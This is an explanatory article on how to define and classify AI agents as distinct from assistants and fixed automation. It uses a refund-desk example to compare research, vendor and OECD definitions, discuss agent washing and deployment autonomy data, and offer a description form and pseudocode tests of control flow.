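# How to define and classify AI agents as distinct from assistants and fixed automation

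## What agents, assistants and fixed automation are, and why people disagree about the terms

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out through software tools, within the permissions someone has given it. People usually define agents by contrast with fixed automation and AI assistants. Fixed automation is software that follows steps and conditions people wrote in advance, such as a script that sends out invoices on the first of each month. An AI assistant is an AI system that answers, drafts or recommends, and leaves it to a person to act. Used this way, the terms classify systems by who chooses the steps and who carries them out.

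Few vendors keep to this usage, and no definition of "AI agent" is generally accepted, as Darous points out in *Agentic AI* (2026), an overview from the French data protection authority's research lab. People commonly call even the simplest chatbot a "conversational agent". Siri and Alexa were first sold as "voice assistants", but similar tools are now often called "conversational agents" too. One system can also combine agents, assistants and fixed automation. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on AI in small and medium-sized companies, distinguishes between scripted process automation, chatbots and "copilots" that help a person within a task, and describes an agentic workflow that can combine all of them.

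### One refund desk, built three ways

An online shop's refund desk, built as fixed automation, is a script that pays a refund if the warehouse has scanned the parcel back in and the item cost under $50. The script leaves all other cases to staff.

An AI assistant at a refund desk reads the customer's complaint and recommends a refund or a refusal. A clerk reads the recommendation, decides, and makes any payment.

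If the desk is built as an AI agent, it receives an instruction to resolve the complaint. It can look up orders, write to the customer and pay up to $200. Nobody has specified which of these steps it should take or in what order.

Suppose a customer writes that a $120 coffee grinder arrived with a cracked lid. The script does nothing, because no parcel has come back and the price is over its limit. The assistant advises the clerk to refund the customer, who waits until the clerk does so. The agent may look up the order, ask the customer a question and refund the $120 within minutes without a clerk's review, even if the customer cracked the lid by dropping the grinder.

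### How a language model comes to act

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text that takes text in and produces a likely continuation. The model cannot make a payment on its own, so someone has to write code that connects it to a payment system. This surrounding code, which also supplies instructions and memory, is called the scaffold. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the present generation of agents as a powerful general-purpose model plus scaffolding for reasoning, memory and tool use.

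The connection works through tool calls. The scaffold adds descriptions of the available functions to the model's input. Instead of an ordinary reply, the model can then produce a tool call, which is a request that names a function and fills in its details, such as the order number to look up. The scaffold runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces its next output. This loop of choosing an action and observing the result continues until the model stops or the scaffold stops it.

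At the refund desk, the loop might start with the scaffold giving the model the shop's instruction, the grinder complaint and the list of functions. The model requests the order record, and the scaffold fetches it. The record shows a delivery four days ago and no earlier refund. The model then requests a message to the customer asking whether the grinder still works, and the customer replies that it does not. The model requests a payment of $120, and the scaffold checks the amount against the $200 limit and pays. If the record had shown an earlier refund for the same grinder, the model might well have chosen a different next step, and no programmer would have written that branch.

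The refund assistant could run on the same language model, but the scaffold around it differs. Companies also change a product's scaffold without changing its name. ChatGPT consisted of a language model alone when OpenAI released it in November 2022. By Darous's chronology, it gained web browsing in March 2023 and, in June 2025, support for a common protocol that lets it work with many more outside applications. Someone who formed a view of ChatGPT in 2022 could therefore reasonably disagree about what it is with someone who formed a view in 2025.

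The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf a system acts. The term comes from law and economics, where a client is the principal and their lawyer is the agent. At the refund desk, the principal is the shop, even though the customer exchanges messages with the system. Permission is what someone allows a system to read, change or spend, regardless of what it is able to do. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers, summarises a permission as "what, how much, until when".

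The difference between capability and permission matters because an agent can misjudge a task. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), a white paper from OpenAI, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a user who asks an AI system to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The system buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The company running the system could have prevented this by blocking any action without explicit approval, or the user could have done so by withholding purchasing authority, and neither safeguard would have required a more capable model.

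### Three research definitions, tried on the refund desk

Researchers used the word "agent" for decades before language models could call tools. The broadest influential definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. Under the definition in its chapter *Intelligent Agents*, an agent is anything an observer could describe as using sensors to perceive its environment and actuators to act on it. For software, the sensory input includes keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and the actions include displaying something on a screen.

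All three refund systems count as agents under Russell and Norvig's definition. The script perceives a scan and a price and sends a payment, and the assistant perceives a complaint and displays a recommendation. Russell and Norvig acknowledge that a pocket calculator also qualifies, but add that analyzing it this way would hardly help anyone understand it. They offer the idea as "a tool for analyzing systems" and explicitly not as a way to separate agents from everything else.

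The same chapter does distinguish the script from the agent by autonomy. For Russell and Norvig, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of on what it perceives, so the script has almost none. But "autonomy" now more often means how far a system is set up to operate without a person's involvement, and the script has a lot of autonomy in this sense because it pays refunds all night unattended. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions, from Russell and Norvig's and Franklin and Graesser's (1997) to recent ones, and found a concern with autonomy in all of them. If the refund script can have almost no autonomy in one sense and a lot in another, that shared concern is weaker evidence that the definitions agree.

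Computer scientists saw the problem of breadth early. Wooldridge and Jennings, in *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, a survey from 1994, noted that if autonomous rational action is enough to make an agent, then a transistor is one. A year later Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, warned that "agent" might become a "noise" term, open to abuse and misuse. They proposed a "weak notion" of agency with four properties:

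- autonomy, meaning operation without direct human intervention and some control over one's own actions and internal state
- social ability, meaning interaction with other agents and possibly with people
- reactivity, meaning a timely response to changes in the environment
- pro-activeness, meaning goal-directed behaviour in which the system takes the initiative

A stronger notion, which they thought more contentious, adds that the designer conceives of the system in mental terms such as belief and intention.

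The refund script fails the weak notion because it takes no initiative. It waits for a scan and applies its rule. The refund agent passes fairly easily, since it looks up what it needs and writes to the customer unprompted. The refund assistant cannot pay, but that alone does not rule it out. In one of the scenarios that open Wooldridge and Jennings's article, a "personal digital assistant" learns of a conference acceptance, searches travel databases without prompting and presents its user with the cheapest options. It books nothing, yet they call its key component an agent. On their view, a refund assistant that only answers when a complaint arrives falls short because it takes no initiative. If it also went through open orders and flagged likely complaints, it might qualify, even with the clerk still making every payment.

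In a later chapter also called *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge counted simple systems as agents and set a stricter test for *intelligent* agents. Under this definition, a thermostat is an agent, and so is a small Unix program that watches for new email and changes an icon. An intelligent agent must also be flexible, which means reactive, pro-active and social at once. Wooldridge uses an ordinary programmed procedure to show what simpler software lacks. A procedure has a goal, in the sense that its author meant it to achieve something. But it doesn't check whether its starting assumptions stay true while it runs, or whether the goal is still worth achieving. The refund script, for example, doesn't check that a scanned parcel contains the returned item, so it would pay a customer who sent back a box of gravel with the right label.

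Shavit and colleagues, writing with language models in mind, define agentic AI systems as those that take actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, "without their behavior having been specified in advance". The last condition excludes the refund script. They propose degrees of "agenticness" rather than a line between agents and other AI systems. Agenticness has four components: the complexity of the goal, the complexity of the environment, adaptability to unexpected circumstances, and independent execution, meaning how reliably the system reaches its goals with limited human intervention. Their example of low adaptability is a rule-based customer-service system.

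Graded this way, the three refund desks rank differently on adaptability and independent execution. The script is the least adaptable but does well on independent execution within its narrow job. The assistant can make sense of a complaint nobody foresaw, but it completes nothing without the clerk. Only the agent scores fairly well on both measures.

| Definition | Refund script | Refund assistant | Refund agent |
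|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | Not an agent | Doubtful; turns on initiative | Agent |
| Wooldridge, later chapter | Agent, not an intelligent one | Agent; intelligent only if it takes the initiative | Intelligent agent |
| Shavit and colleagues | Excluded: behaviour specified in advance | Low degree: the clerk completes every case | Higher degree |

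### Definitions in the trade

The people who build and sell these systems mostly use shorter definitions. The programmer Simon Willison has collected them in *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*. In May 2025, Anthropic's Hannah Moran defined agents as "models using tools in a loop", and Willison settled on a close variant that adds a goal. That autumn, OpenAI described an agent in its press material as a system that can "do work independently on behalf of the user". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared an agent to an employee or an intern.

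Whether the same product counts as an agent depends on the definition used. In October 2025 Karpathy said that agents in his sense did not yet work and would take about a decade. Willison, using the definition "tools in a loop", replied that coding agents were already here. At the refund desk, the loop definition includes the agent and excludes the script, but it also includes an assistant that searches order records several times before recommending anything. OpenAI's definition, taken literally, also covers the script, unless the word "AI" excludes it.

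Willison's main complaint, in a note on *Building effective agents*, is that most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. Anthropic reports that some of its customers use the word for fully autonomous systems and others for workflows that follow predefined steps. Vendors also disagree about human sign-off. Rijo (2026), in *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots*, reports that the marketing software firm Klaviyo includes it in its definition, while Amazon's guide excludes it. A refund system that prepares the whole case and then waits for a clerk to approve the payment could be an agent by Klaviyo's definition but not by Amazon's.

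### What the OECD found when it compared definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) looked for common ground among definitions of agents in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper dated 13 February 2026. The paper breaks the OECD's existing definition of an AI system into elements and checks which of them appear in other definitions of agents. According to *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, an article in the advertising trade publication PPC Land, all 18 sources compared mention objectives and outputs, and the outputs are typically actions. Autonomy is also prevalent. Influence on the environment and adaptiveness appear often but not always, and only 4 sources mention data or input.

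Sources agree on some elements of an agent, but the most widely shared ones do not distinguish the refund script from the refund agent, because the script also has an objective, produces an action and runs without a clerk. Adaptiveness would distinguish them, but some sources leave it out. The OECD's definition of an AI system gives another reason to exclude the script. It requires that the system *infer* from its input how to generate an output, and a rule that a programmer wrote by hand is hard to describe as inference. On that reading, the script is not an AI system, so it cannot be an AI agent.

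The paper also distinguishes AI agents from agentic AI, terms that the industry uses interchangeably. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, the OECD's own summary, describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, uses tools as needed and adapts to changing inputs. Agentic AI generally means several co-ordinated agents that divide up a task and pursue complex objectives over longer periods with little supervision. The refund agent is an AI agent. If the shop added a second agent to check for fraud and a third to pursue the courier for compensation, and the three passed work to one another, the whole system would be agentic AI.

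That distinction is useful, but other sources don't always follow it. Shavit and colleagues use "agentic AI system" for a single system with a high degree of agenticness. *Lost in Definition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies "agentic AI" to everything from basic chat assistants to complex autonomous workflows. Regulators have added their own definitions.

The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which helps clarify the double meaning in the textbook definition. As PPC Land reports it, autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement, and agency is the capacity to formulate goals independently, reason over the long term and adapt strategically. A thermostat or the refund script can have autonomy without agency. Read strictly, the OECD's terms also allow an AI agent to have little agency, and few commercial products would meet the standard for it. The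 refund agent, for example, works out how to resolve a complaint, but the shop chose the goal.

The paper describes four levels of autonomy: the system only recommends, acts once a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no human involvement. The refund assistant is at the lowest level. The script and the agent are both at the highest level, up to their payment limits.

### Why breadth suits a textbook and causes trouble in a rule

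Russell and Norvig wanted one vocabulary for vacuum cleaners, automated taxis and web software, from which to draw principles of design. Their definition could be broad enough to include a calculator because being classed as an agent had no practical consequences. According to Wooldridge, a related reason researchers never agreed on a definition is that the attributes that matter differ by field. Learning from experience, for example, is essential in some applications and undesirable in others. Scientists can work without a shared definition by stating the one they use. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that could send email and run commands on a computer, borrows a working definition and expressly declines to settle where advanced assistants end and agents begin.

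Suppose a law required every operator of an AI agent to log each action and keep someone available to stop the system. Under the textbook definition, the shop would have to keep logs for its refund script, and arguably for the office thermostat. Officials would then have to enforce an absurd requirement or ignore the law's wording, and a business could not tell from that wording which they would do.

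Narrowing the definition creates the opposite problem of letting systems escape regulation. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying autonomous agents, reserves the term for systems with a language model in control that keep persistent state across interactions, make multi-step plans, call outside tools and can act without approval at every step. Those criteria may work for defining a field of study. But if the imagined law used them, the shop could escape it by wiping the refund agent's memory after each complaint, even though the agent would still pay the same money to the same people. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven regulatory instruments and policy frameworks, argues that such texts can have this effect, creating safe harbours for the design decisions that determine whether a system causes harm.

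Shavit and colleagues propose treating agency as a matter of degree. This describes the systems better than a yes-or-no label, but a legal duty needs a threshold, and the four components don't determine where to set it. A drafter can sometimes avoid the word "agent" and name the feature that causes the worry. If the worry is the shop paying out money without a clerk checking, a rule about unattended payments would cover the refund agent but not the assistant. It would also cover the script, and perhaps it should, because a script with a misplaced decimal point in its $50 limit can pay out many refunds overnight.

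## Describing the deployed system before naming it

A definition of "AI agent" applies to a deployed configuration, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, with its tools, permissions and approval settings, doing a job in a particular organisation. "Claude", for instance, is the name of both a family of language models from Anthropic and several products built on them, and neither the family nor the products can be classified without these details.

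### One model in two scaffolds

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four components: the model, the "harness" of instructions and guardrails it works under, the tools, and the environment, which includes the files and systems the agent can reach.

Suppose the employee uploads a photo of a hotel receipt to a chat window that has no tools. The model can read the amount, suggest an expense category and draft the claim, but the employee has to enter it in the company's expense system. In this configuration the model is part of an AI assistant.

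Now suppose the company connects the same model to the expense software, and the employee tells it to submit the receipts. It transcribes each photo, picks a category and files the claim. If the software flags the hotel for exceeding the nightly cap, the model may request permission to look up the expense policy on the shared drive, then try again. Although the model is the same, the second configuration is an AI agent because it chooses its steps and carries them out.

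Settings also matter within a single scaffold. Users of Anthropic's apps can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so Claude can, for example, read a calendar freely but ask before sending an invitation. If the employee's company blocks the action that files a claim, the expense agent can only prepare claims for someone else to file, which makes it much closer to an assistant.

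Readers can't learn any of this from a brand name such as "ChatGPT". Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that most use of Claude a year earlier was conversation between a user and an assistant, whereas sessions now increasingly consist of long-running agentic tasks.

### What a vendor's label is worth

CSIS compared leading firms' published definitions of "agent" on seven features: autonomy, reliance on a large language model, learning from feedback, memory, planning, collaboration with people or other systems, and perception of the environment. Autonomy was the only feature that all the firms required.

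Firms disagree about what counts as an agent. IBM and Amazon Web Services describe a spectrum that begins with simple reactive agents following strict rules, which would include the refund script. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, but McKinsey seems to include them, since it tells readers that anyone who has asked a model for a sonnet has already encountered a rudimentary agent. A buyer who sees the word "agent" on a product page can infer little more than that the vendor claims some kind of autonomy. CSIS compared definitions but did not test products, so its comparison can't show how many products are falsely labeled as agents.

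Vendors may also have reasons to pick a misleading label, and CSIS describes two. They can sell a modest tool as transformational by calling basic automation an agent, or avoid scrutiny by calling a powerful tool-using system an assistant. CSIS infers both reasons from what vendors stand to gain and gives no documented cases.

An experiment with software buyers casts some doubt on the sales motive. Macdonald (2026), in *Your customers don’t just want an agent. They want agents*, reports that the behavioural consultancy Irrational Labs showed 1,014 US buyers a marketing page for a calendar, social media or accounting product. Each product's features stayed the same, but the page described them without the word "agent", as one agent, or as a team of agents. Calling the product an agent did not make people more willing to buy it. Calling it a team of agents raised willingness by 6.3 percentage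 points compared with calling it one agent, but the increase compared with leaving the word out was not statistically significant.

The experiment recorded only what buyers said they would do, and it covered only products for small businesses. CSIS warns that defence procurement documents may ask for "agentic capabilities" without defining them. A vendor answering such a tender has to use the term, whatever its effect on sales elsewhere.

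### Gartner's estimate of "agent washing"

Selling simpler software as an agent is usually called "agent washing". According to a widely repeated figure, only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors are "real". The figure comes from a press release that the research firm Gartner (2025) issued on 25 June, mainly to announce its prediction that organisations would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027.

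The release defines agent washing as the rebranding of AI assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation (software that repeats scripted office tasks) "without substantial agentic capabilities". It doesn't list the 130 vendors, give a test for "substantial" or "real", or explain how Gartner counted them. It does include a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but only about how much their organisations had invested in agentic AI. A disclaimer in Gartner's *Content Compliance Policy* describes its publications as opinions that "should not be construed as statements of fact".

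The estimate doesn't yield a reliable percentage either. The share of real vendors is 6.5% if "thousands" means 2,000 and 2.6% if it means 5,000. The count also depends on how strictly Gartner defined an agent, and its definition was probably strict. In the same release, its analyst Anushree Verma said that current models lacked the maturity and agency to achieve complex business goals autonomously. Many more vendors would have qualified under Willison's definition, "tools in a loop" with a goal.

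Other publishers have since changed the figure. ITPro's *‘Agent washing’ is here* reports 130 products instead of 130 vendors, although one vendor can sell several products. *Complimentary Gartner Report*, a sales page from the vendor OneReach.ai, compares the 130 with "over a thousand" providers and presents the company as an example of an agent specialist.

The meaning of "agent washing" also varies. In August, Gartner (2025) used it for the mistake of calling AI assistants agents. *Agent Washing*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, extends the term to companies that have an agent but overstate its autonomy or reliability, or fail to disclose its risks. The number of cases counted would therefore depend on the definition used.

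Gartner called agent-washing "commonplace" in IT Brew's *How to shop for software in the era of agent-washing* (2025), and in May Gartner (2026) warned that vendors of supply chain planning software were relabelling conventional automation as agentic. Gartner (2025) also surveyed 413 marketing technology leaders, and 45% of those with agents in pilots or production said that vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. The survey doesn't measure mislabelling, because a genuine agent can also fall short.

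The estimate of 130 is reasonable evidence that analysts who follow this market thought relabelling was common in mid-2025. It doesn't reliably show how common it was, and a buyer can't use it to judge a particular product.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. ITPro describes Google's Remy as an agent in the style of the open-source agent OpenClaw, but its headline quotes a line that Remy turns the Gemini app into "a true assistant". The wording may only be meant to sound friendly, but it could mislead a buyer who takes "assistant" to mean that a person carries out every action.

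### Does agency belong to the system or to its setting?

If the label is unreliable, evaluators have to examine the system itself, but they disagree about how far that examination should extend. CSIS favours a relational view, on which agency arises from how technology, people and institutions fit together. On this view, an evaluator should look at where a system sits in a workflow and what authority people have delegated to it. On the alternative view, which CSIS calls internalist, agency is a property of the technical system and lies in how it represents the world and turns inputs into actions.

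The case for the relational view is easiest to see in a system that only recommends. Suppose the clerk who uses the refund assistant handles twenty complaints a day and reads each one. The shop then cuts staff, gives the clerk sixty complaints an hour and requires a written reason whenever the clerk doesn't follow a recommendation. The clerk will probably start following almost every recommendation, so the software will largely determine who gets a refund, even though it hasn't changed.

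CSIS gives a military example in which a command buys a "simple planning assistant" and finds that it has changed the planning cycle, reduced debate and made it unclear who is responsible for a bad decision. Testing the model alone would not reveal these effects. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of AI in workplaces, describes a related problem, "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers still answer for outcomes after some or all of the authority over those outcomes has moved to the AI system.

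The first argument for the property view comes from the refund script. The shop has delegated authority to the script, which can pay refunds under $50 without anyone's approval. If delegated authority made something an agent, the script would be one. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) avoids this result by separating a mandate from a minimum standard of agenthood. It calls a system with a mandate a "delegated agent" only if the system also meets that standard, and otherwise a "delegated system".

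The property view also makes classifications easier to check. Before any customer installs a system, a vendor can test whether it chooses its own steps, and an auditor can repeat the test. Neither can easily find out how closely the shop's clerks read its recommendations. If the class depended on that, the shop would have to reclassify its software whenever clerks read less carefully, such as during the December rush.

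The property view works better for choosing between "script", "assistant" and "agent", provided that it is applied to the system as configured, with its actual tools and permissions. The facts that the relational view emphasises are still needed to judge what could go wrong and who would answer for it. CSIS allows for this combination, since it recommends keeping technical benchmarks and safety certification for specific tasks within a broader relational approach.

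*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) takes a more radical position and rejects the word "agent" altogether. It argues that agency requires one's own intentions, conscious decision and ultimately responsibility, whereas AI systems get their purposes from outside. It also argues that calling them independent agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that program, buy and deploy them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid the philosophical objection by using an account of AI agency that does not require human-like mental states. The worry about diverted attention remains, and it is a good reason to name a responsible person in any description of a system.

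### How a classification expires

A correct description of a system can go out of date because people change how they use it. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment rather than a fixed property of a model. The model's behaviour, the user's oversight and the product's design all shape it.

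Anthropic used data from Claude Code, its coding agent, where it could follow whole sessions. It also sampled 998,481 individual tool calls from its public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, but could not reliably link those calls into sessions. It counted an AI system as an agent if the system had tools that let it take actions. It had Claude classify features such as risk, autonomy and human involvement.

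At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets these figures to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and watch the work, intervening when something goes wrong.

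That is plausible, but some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting to begin with than those who left.

The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, and this barely changed. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic also points to growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product. Checking the model's version number is therefore not enough to classify a deployment.

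On the API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Claude inferred both figures from limited context. In checks, it sometimes labeled tool calls as having human involvement when they had none, but it also had no access to any review that happened later in a customer's own systems. The study covers one provider over a few months, and nearly half of the API's tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test results more easily than in law or medicine.

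A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and one from an expert to about twelve, so the same product does more between check-ins for some users than for others. The study excluded non-interactive use, where a person is least likely to be watching, and again relied on a model to interpret the transcripts.

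Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from 14 August 2026, new sessions on several plans would by default no longer ask the user to approve each action. Instead, an automated check reviews each tool call and blocks those it classifies as risky. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the new default to most Claude apps on those plans.

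An organisation that recorded in July that its system "asks a person before every action" could find that record wrong in late August, even if it had changed no settings. The record may already have been wrong in July. In June, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and users approved 97% of the prompts they did receive.

Supervision can also weaken because there is more to supervise. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic is an extreme case, but any organisation that has recorded "staff review all output" could check whether staff still have time to do so.

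### A one-page description form

The form below puts the description before the name. Several rows adapt questions that CSIS proposes for classifying systems. These questions cover a system's place in a workflow, the authority people delegate to it, the people and systems it works with, who is accountable, how earlier design choices affect later outputs, and which human routines change. The right-hand column describes the refund agent, with some details invented for illustration.

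| Item | What to record | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Product, version and date of this description | Refund desk 1.0, 1 March |
| Model | Name, version and who can replace it | Hosted language model; the vendor updates it |
| Scaffold | Instructions, memory and limits on the loop | "Resolve the complaint"; no memory between complaints; at most 20 tool calls |
| Tools | Every function the system can call | Order lookup, customer messages, payments |
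| Permissions | What it may read, change or spend, and with whose credentials | Reads all orders; pays up to $200 from the shop's account |
| Trigger | What starts a run | A new complaint |
| Approval points | Which actions wait for a person, and who can switch this off | None up to $200; larger refunds go to a clerk; the manager can change the limit |
| Place in the workflow | Whether it generates options, routes information or executes decisions | Executes decisions; no clerk sees the payment first |
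| Other participants | People and other AI systems it works with | Customers; no other AI systems |
| Supervision | Who monitors it, how often, and how they can stop it | A clerk checks 20 cases each Friday and can suspend payments |
| Accountability | Who answers for the outcome, and whether they can change the system | Head of customer service, who can change the instructions |
| Earlier choices | Past design decisions that still shape results | The shop based the $200 limit on last year's prices |
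| Changed routines | What people now do differently | Clerks no longer read most complaints |
| Evidence | How someone checked the entries | Settings page, payment log and ten test complaints |

The evidence row guards against copying the vendor's label into the form. If the only source for an entry is a sales page, the person filling in the form should say so. For approval points, a log of what happened is better evidence than a policy document, because users may have switched the approvals off.

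### Changes that call for reclassification

Some changes to a deployment make it necessary to fill in the form again and reconsider the class:

- A new tool. If the shop gives the refund assistant a payment function, it may become an agent overnight.
- Wider credentials. Raising the refund agent's limit from $200 to $2,000 leaves it an agent, but a mistake could now cost ten times as much.
- An approval switched off, whether by an administrator, by a user who clicks "don't ask again", or by a vendor that changes the default.
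- A new trigger. A system that used to start when a clerk pressed a button might now start whenever an email arrives, including an email from a fraudster.
- A different model or new instructions, since either can change which steps the system chooses even if its tools stay the same.
- A connection to another AI system that can pass it work or act on its output.
- A change in the work around it, such as fewer reviewers or many more cases for each one.

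A new product name doesn't require reclassification if the configuration is the same. Because vendors can change models and defaults remotely, an organisation also needs to check the form on a regular schedule, even when its own staff have changed nothing.

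## Testing whether the steps are fixed in advance

A program's control flow is the order in which its steps run. The test that separates fixed automation from agents is whether the model or prewritten code decides that order while the system is running.

An evaluator can apply the test by reading the scaffold, finding each point where more than one step could follow, and checking whether a written condition or the model's output determines the next step. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, which is unrelated to the Anthropic study with a similar title, also scores an agent's autonomy from its code. This avoids the cost and risk of running the agent.

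### Four refund desks in pseudocode

The refund script contains no model, and a written condition picks the next step:

```
when the warehouse scans a returned parcel:
    if price < 50: pay_refund
    otherwise:     send_to_staff
```

A fixed workflow can call a model and still run the same steps every time:

```
when a complaint arrives:
    order   = look_up_order(complaint)
    summary = model("Summarise this complaint", complaint)
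    send_to_staff(order, summary)
```

In a router, the model's answer picks one of several branches:

```
when a complaint arrives:
    kind = model("Answer DAMAGED, LATE or OTHER", complaint)
    if kind is DAMAGED: send_return_label
    if kind is LATE:    ask_courier_for_location
    otherwise:          send_to_staff
```

In an open loop, the model picks each tool and decides when to stop:

```
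history = [instruction, complaint]
repeat up to 20 times:
    choice = model(history, tools)
    if choice is a final reply: send it and stop
    result = run(choice)
    add choice and result to history
```

Nothing in the open loop requires the system to look up an order before paying a refund. The limit of 20 rounds can end a run early, but it doesn't determine which steps the system takes.

The shop can test all three of the router's paths before launch. With the refund agent's three tools, the open loop allows more than five billion different sequences of up to 20 tool calls, which is too many to test, even without counting differences in what each message says or how large each payment is.

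### Why unpredictable output is not the same as choosing steps

The workflow that summarises complaints may word its summary differently each time, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, but it still looks up the order, writes the summary and sends both to staff. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a workflow as a fixed graph that joins nondeterministic parts in a deterministic structure. Because developers fix the graph in advance, software can extract it from the source code and check it before the workflow runs. On a test set built from 135 faulty workflows, the paper's analyser found 84% of the faults, and 91% of its warnings were correct.

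One reported workflow ran up a $47,000 bill on a job that should have cost less than $50. A step called "analyze" passed its results to a step called "verify", and the code always sent control from "verify" back to "analyze". Nobody expected the bill, but the endless loop was in the code from the start and did not depend on any model's output.

Running a system repeatedly and comparing the results is a useful measure of its consistency, but it doesn't settle the system's class. A script that picks 5% of refunds at random for a clerk to check is unpredictable, even though it contains no model. If most complaints are about cracked lids, a refund agent running in an open loop can be quite predictable, and may look up the order, message the customer and pay, in that sequence, hundreds of times in a row. It is still an agent, because the model picks the sequence each time and could pick another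 for an unusual complaint.

### Where Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face draw the line

In *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic use "agentic systems" to cover both workflows and agents. In a workflow, such as routing, models and tools run through code paths that developers have defined, whereas in an agent the model directs its own process and its use of tools.

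Two other designs that Schluntz and Zhang call workflows are harder to classify. In one, a central model splits a task into subtasks that nobody listed in advance and hands them to other models. In the other, one model criticises another's work over several rounds, and in a search task the critic decides whether more searching is worthwhile. Developers fix the overall structure of both designs, but a model decides how much work to do within it.

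OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* requires an agent's model to manage the execution of its task. The model must recognise when the task is complete, correct its actions if needed and select tools as the situation changes. Simple chatbots and sentiment classifiers don't qualify as agents, because their models don't control execution. A router probably doesn't qualify either, since its model does nothing more after picking a branch. But the guide's examples include a "triage agent" that passes each customer to the right specialist agent.

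The two companies also use "workflow" differently. OpenAI uses it to mean the sequence of steps a task requires, such as those for booking a restaurant, so an agent executes workflows. Schluntz and Zhang use it to mean a kind of system that they contrast with agents. A buyer who reads "agentic workflow" in a brochure can't tell from the phrase who or what decides the steps.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and tools, defines agents in *What are agents?* as programs in which a language model's output controls the workflow. It treats this control as a matter of degree and rates it in stars. A program gets no stars if the model's output has no effect on the program's flow, and one star if it is a router. It gets two if the model picks a function and its inputs, or decides whether a loop continues. It gets three if one agentic workflow can start another, or if the model acts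 by writing code. A version of the scale in Hugging Face's online course gives the loop three stars instead of two.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) add a column to the ladder showing who is in control. With a router, people control how each function works and the system controls when it runs. With a multi-step agent, people control only which functions exist. At the top level, a model creates and executes new code. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop systems that can do this beyond predefined constraints.

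| Program | Schluntz and Zhang | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund script | Outside: no model | Conventional software | Outside: no model |
| Workflow with a summary step | Workflow | Not an agent | No stars |
| Router | Workflow | Probably not an agent | One star |
| Open loop | Agent | Agent | Two stars, or three in the course |

Researchers also disagree about how to classify loops. Reflexion is a design in which a model reviews its earlier attempts and tries again. *CB-Orchestrator* (2026) lists it among agentic workflows, while *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) places it towards the autonomous end of the scale.

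The open loop is the best place to draw the line in a yes-or-no classification. People can list a router's paths and approve each one, so a router is closer to fixed automation in which a model decides one condition. This argument is weaker when a system chains many routers. Ten in a row with three branches each give 59,049 paths, and few teams would test them all. It is then useful to record the number of model-chosen branches alongside the class.

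Some systems fix certain steps in advance and let a model choose others. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes a design in which a written program runs the task and calls a model where judgement is needed. The program may let the model choose the next stage, or give it an open-ended job inside a loop with a step limit. *Workflow vs. Agent* describes a refund desk in which a script handles simple refunds and an agent handles the rest. A single label for the whole system would hide that split, so the evaluator should say which part is the agent.

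### Franklin and Graesser's payroll program

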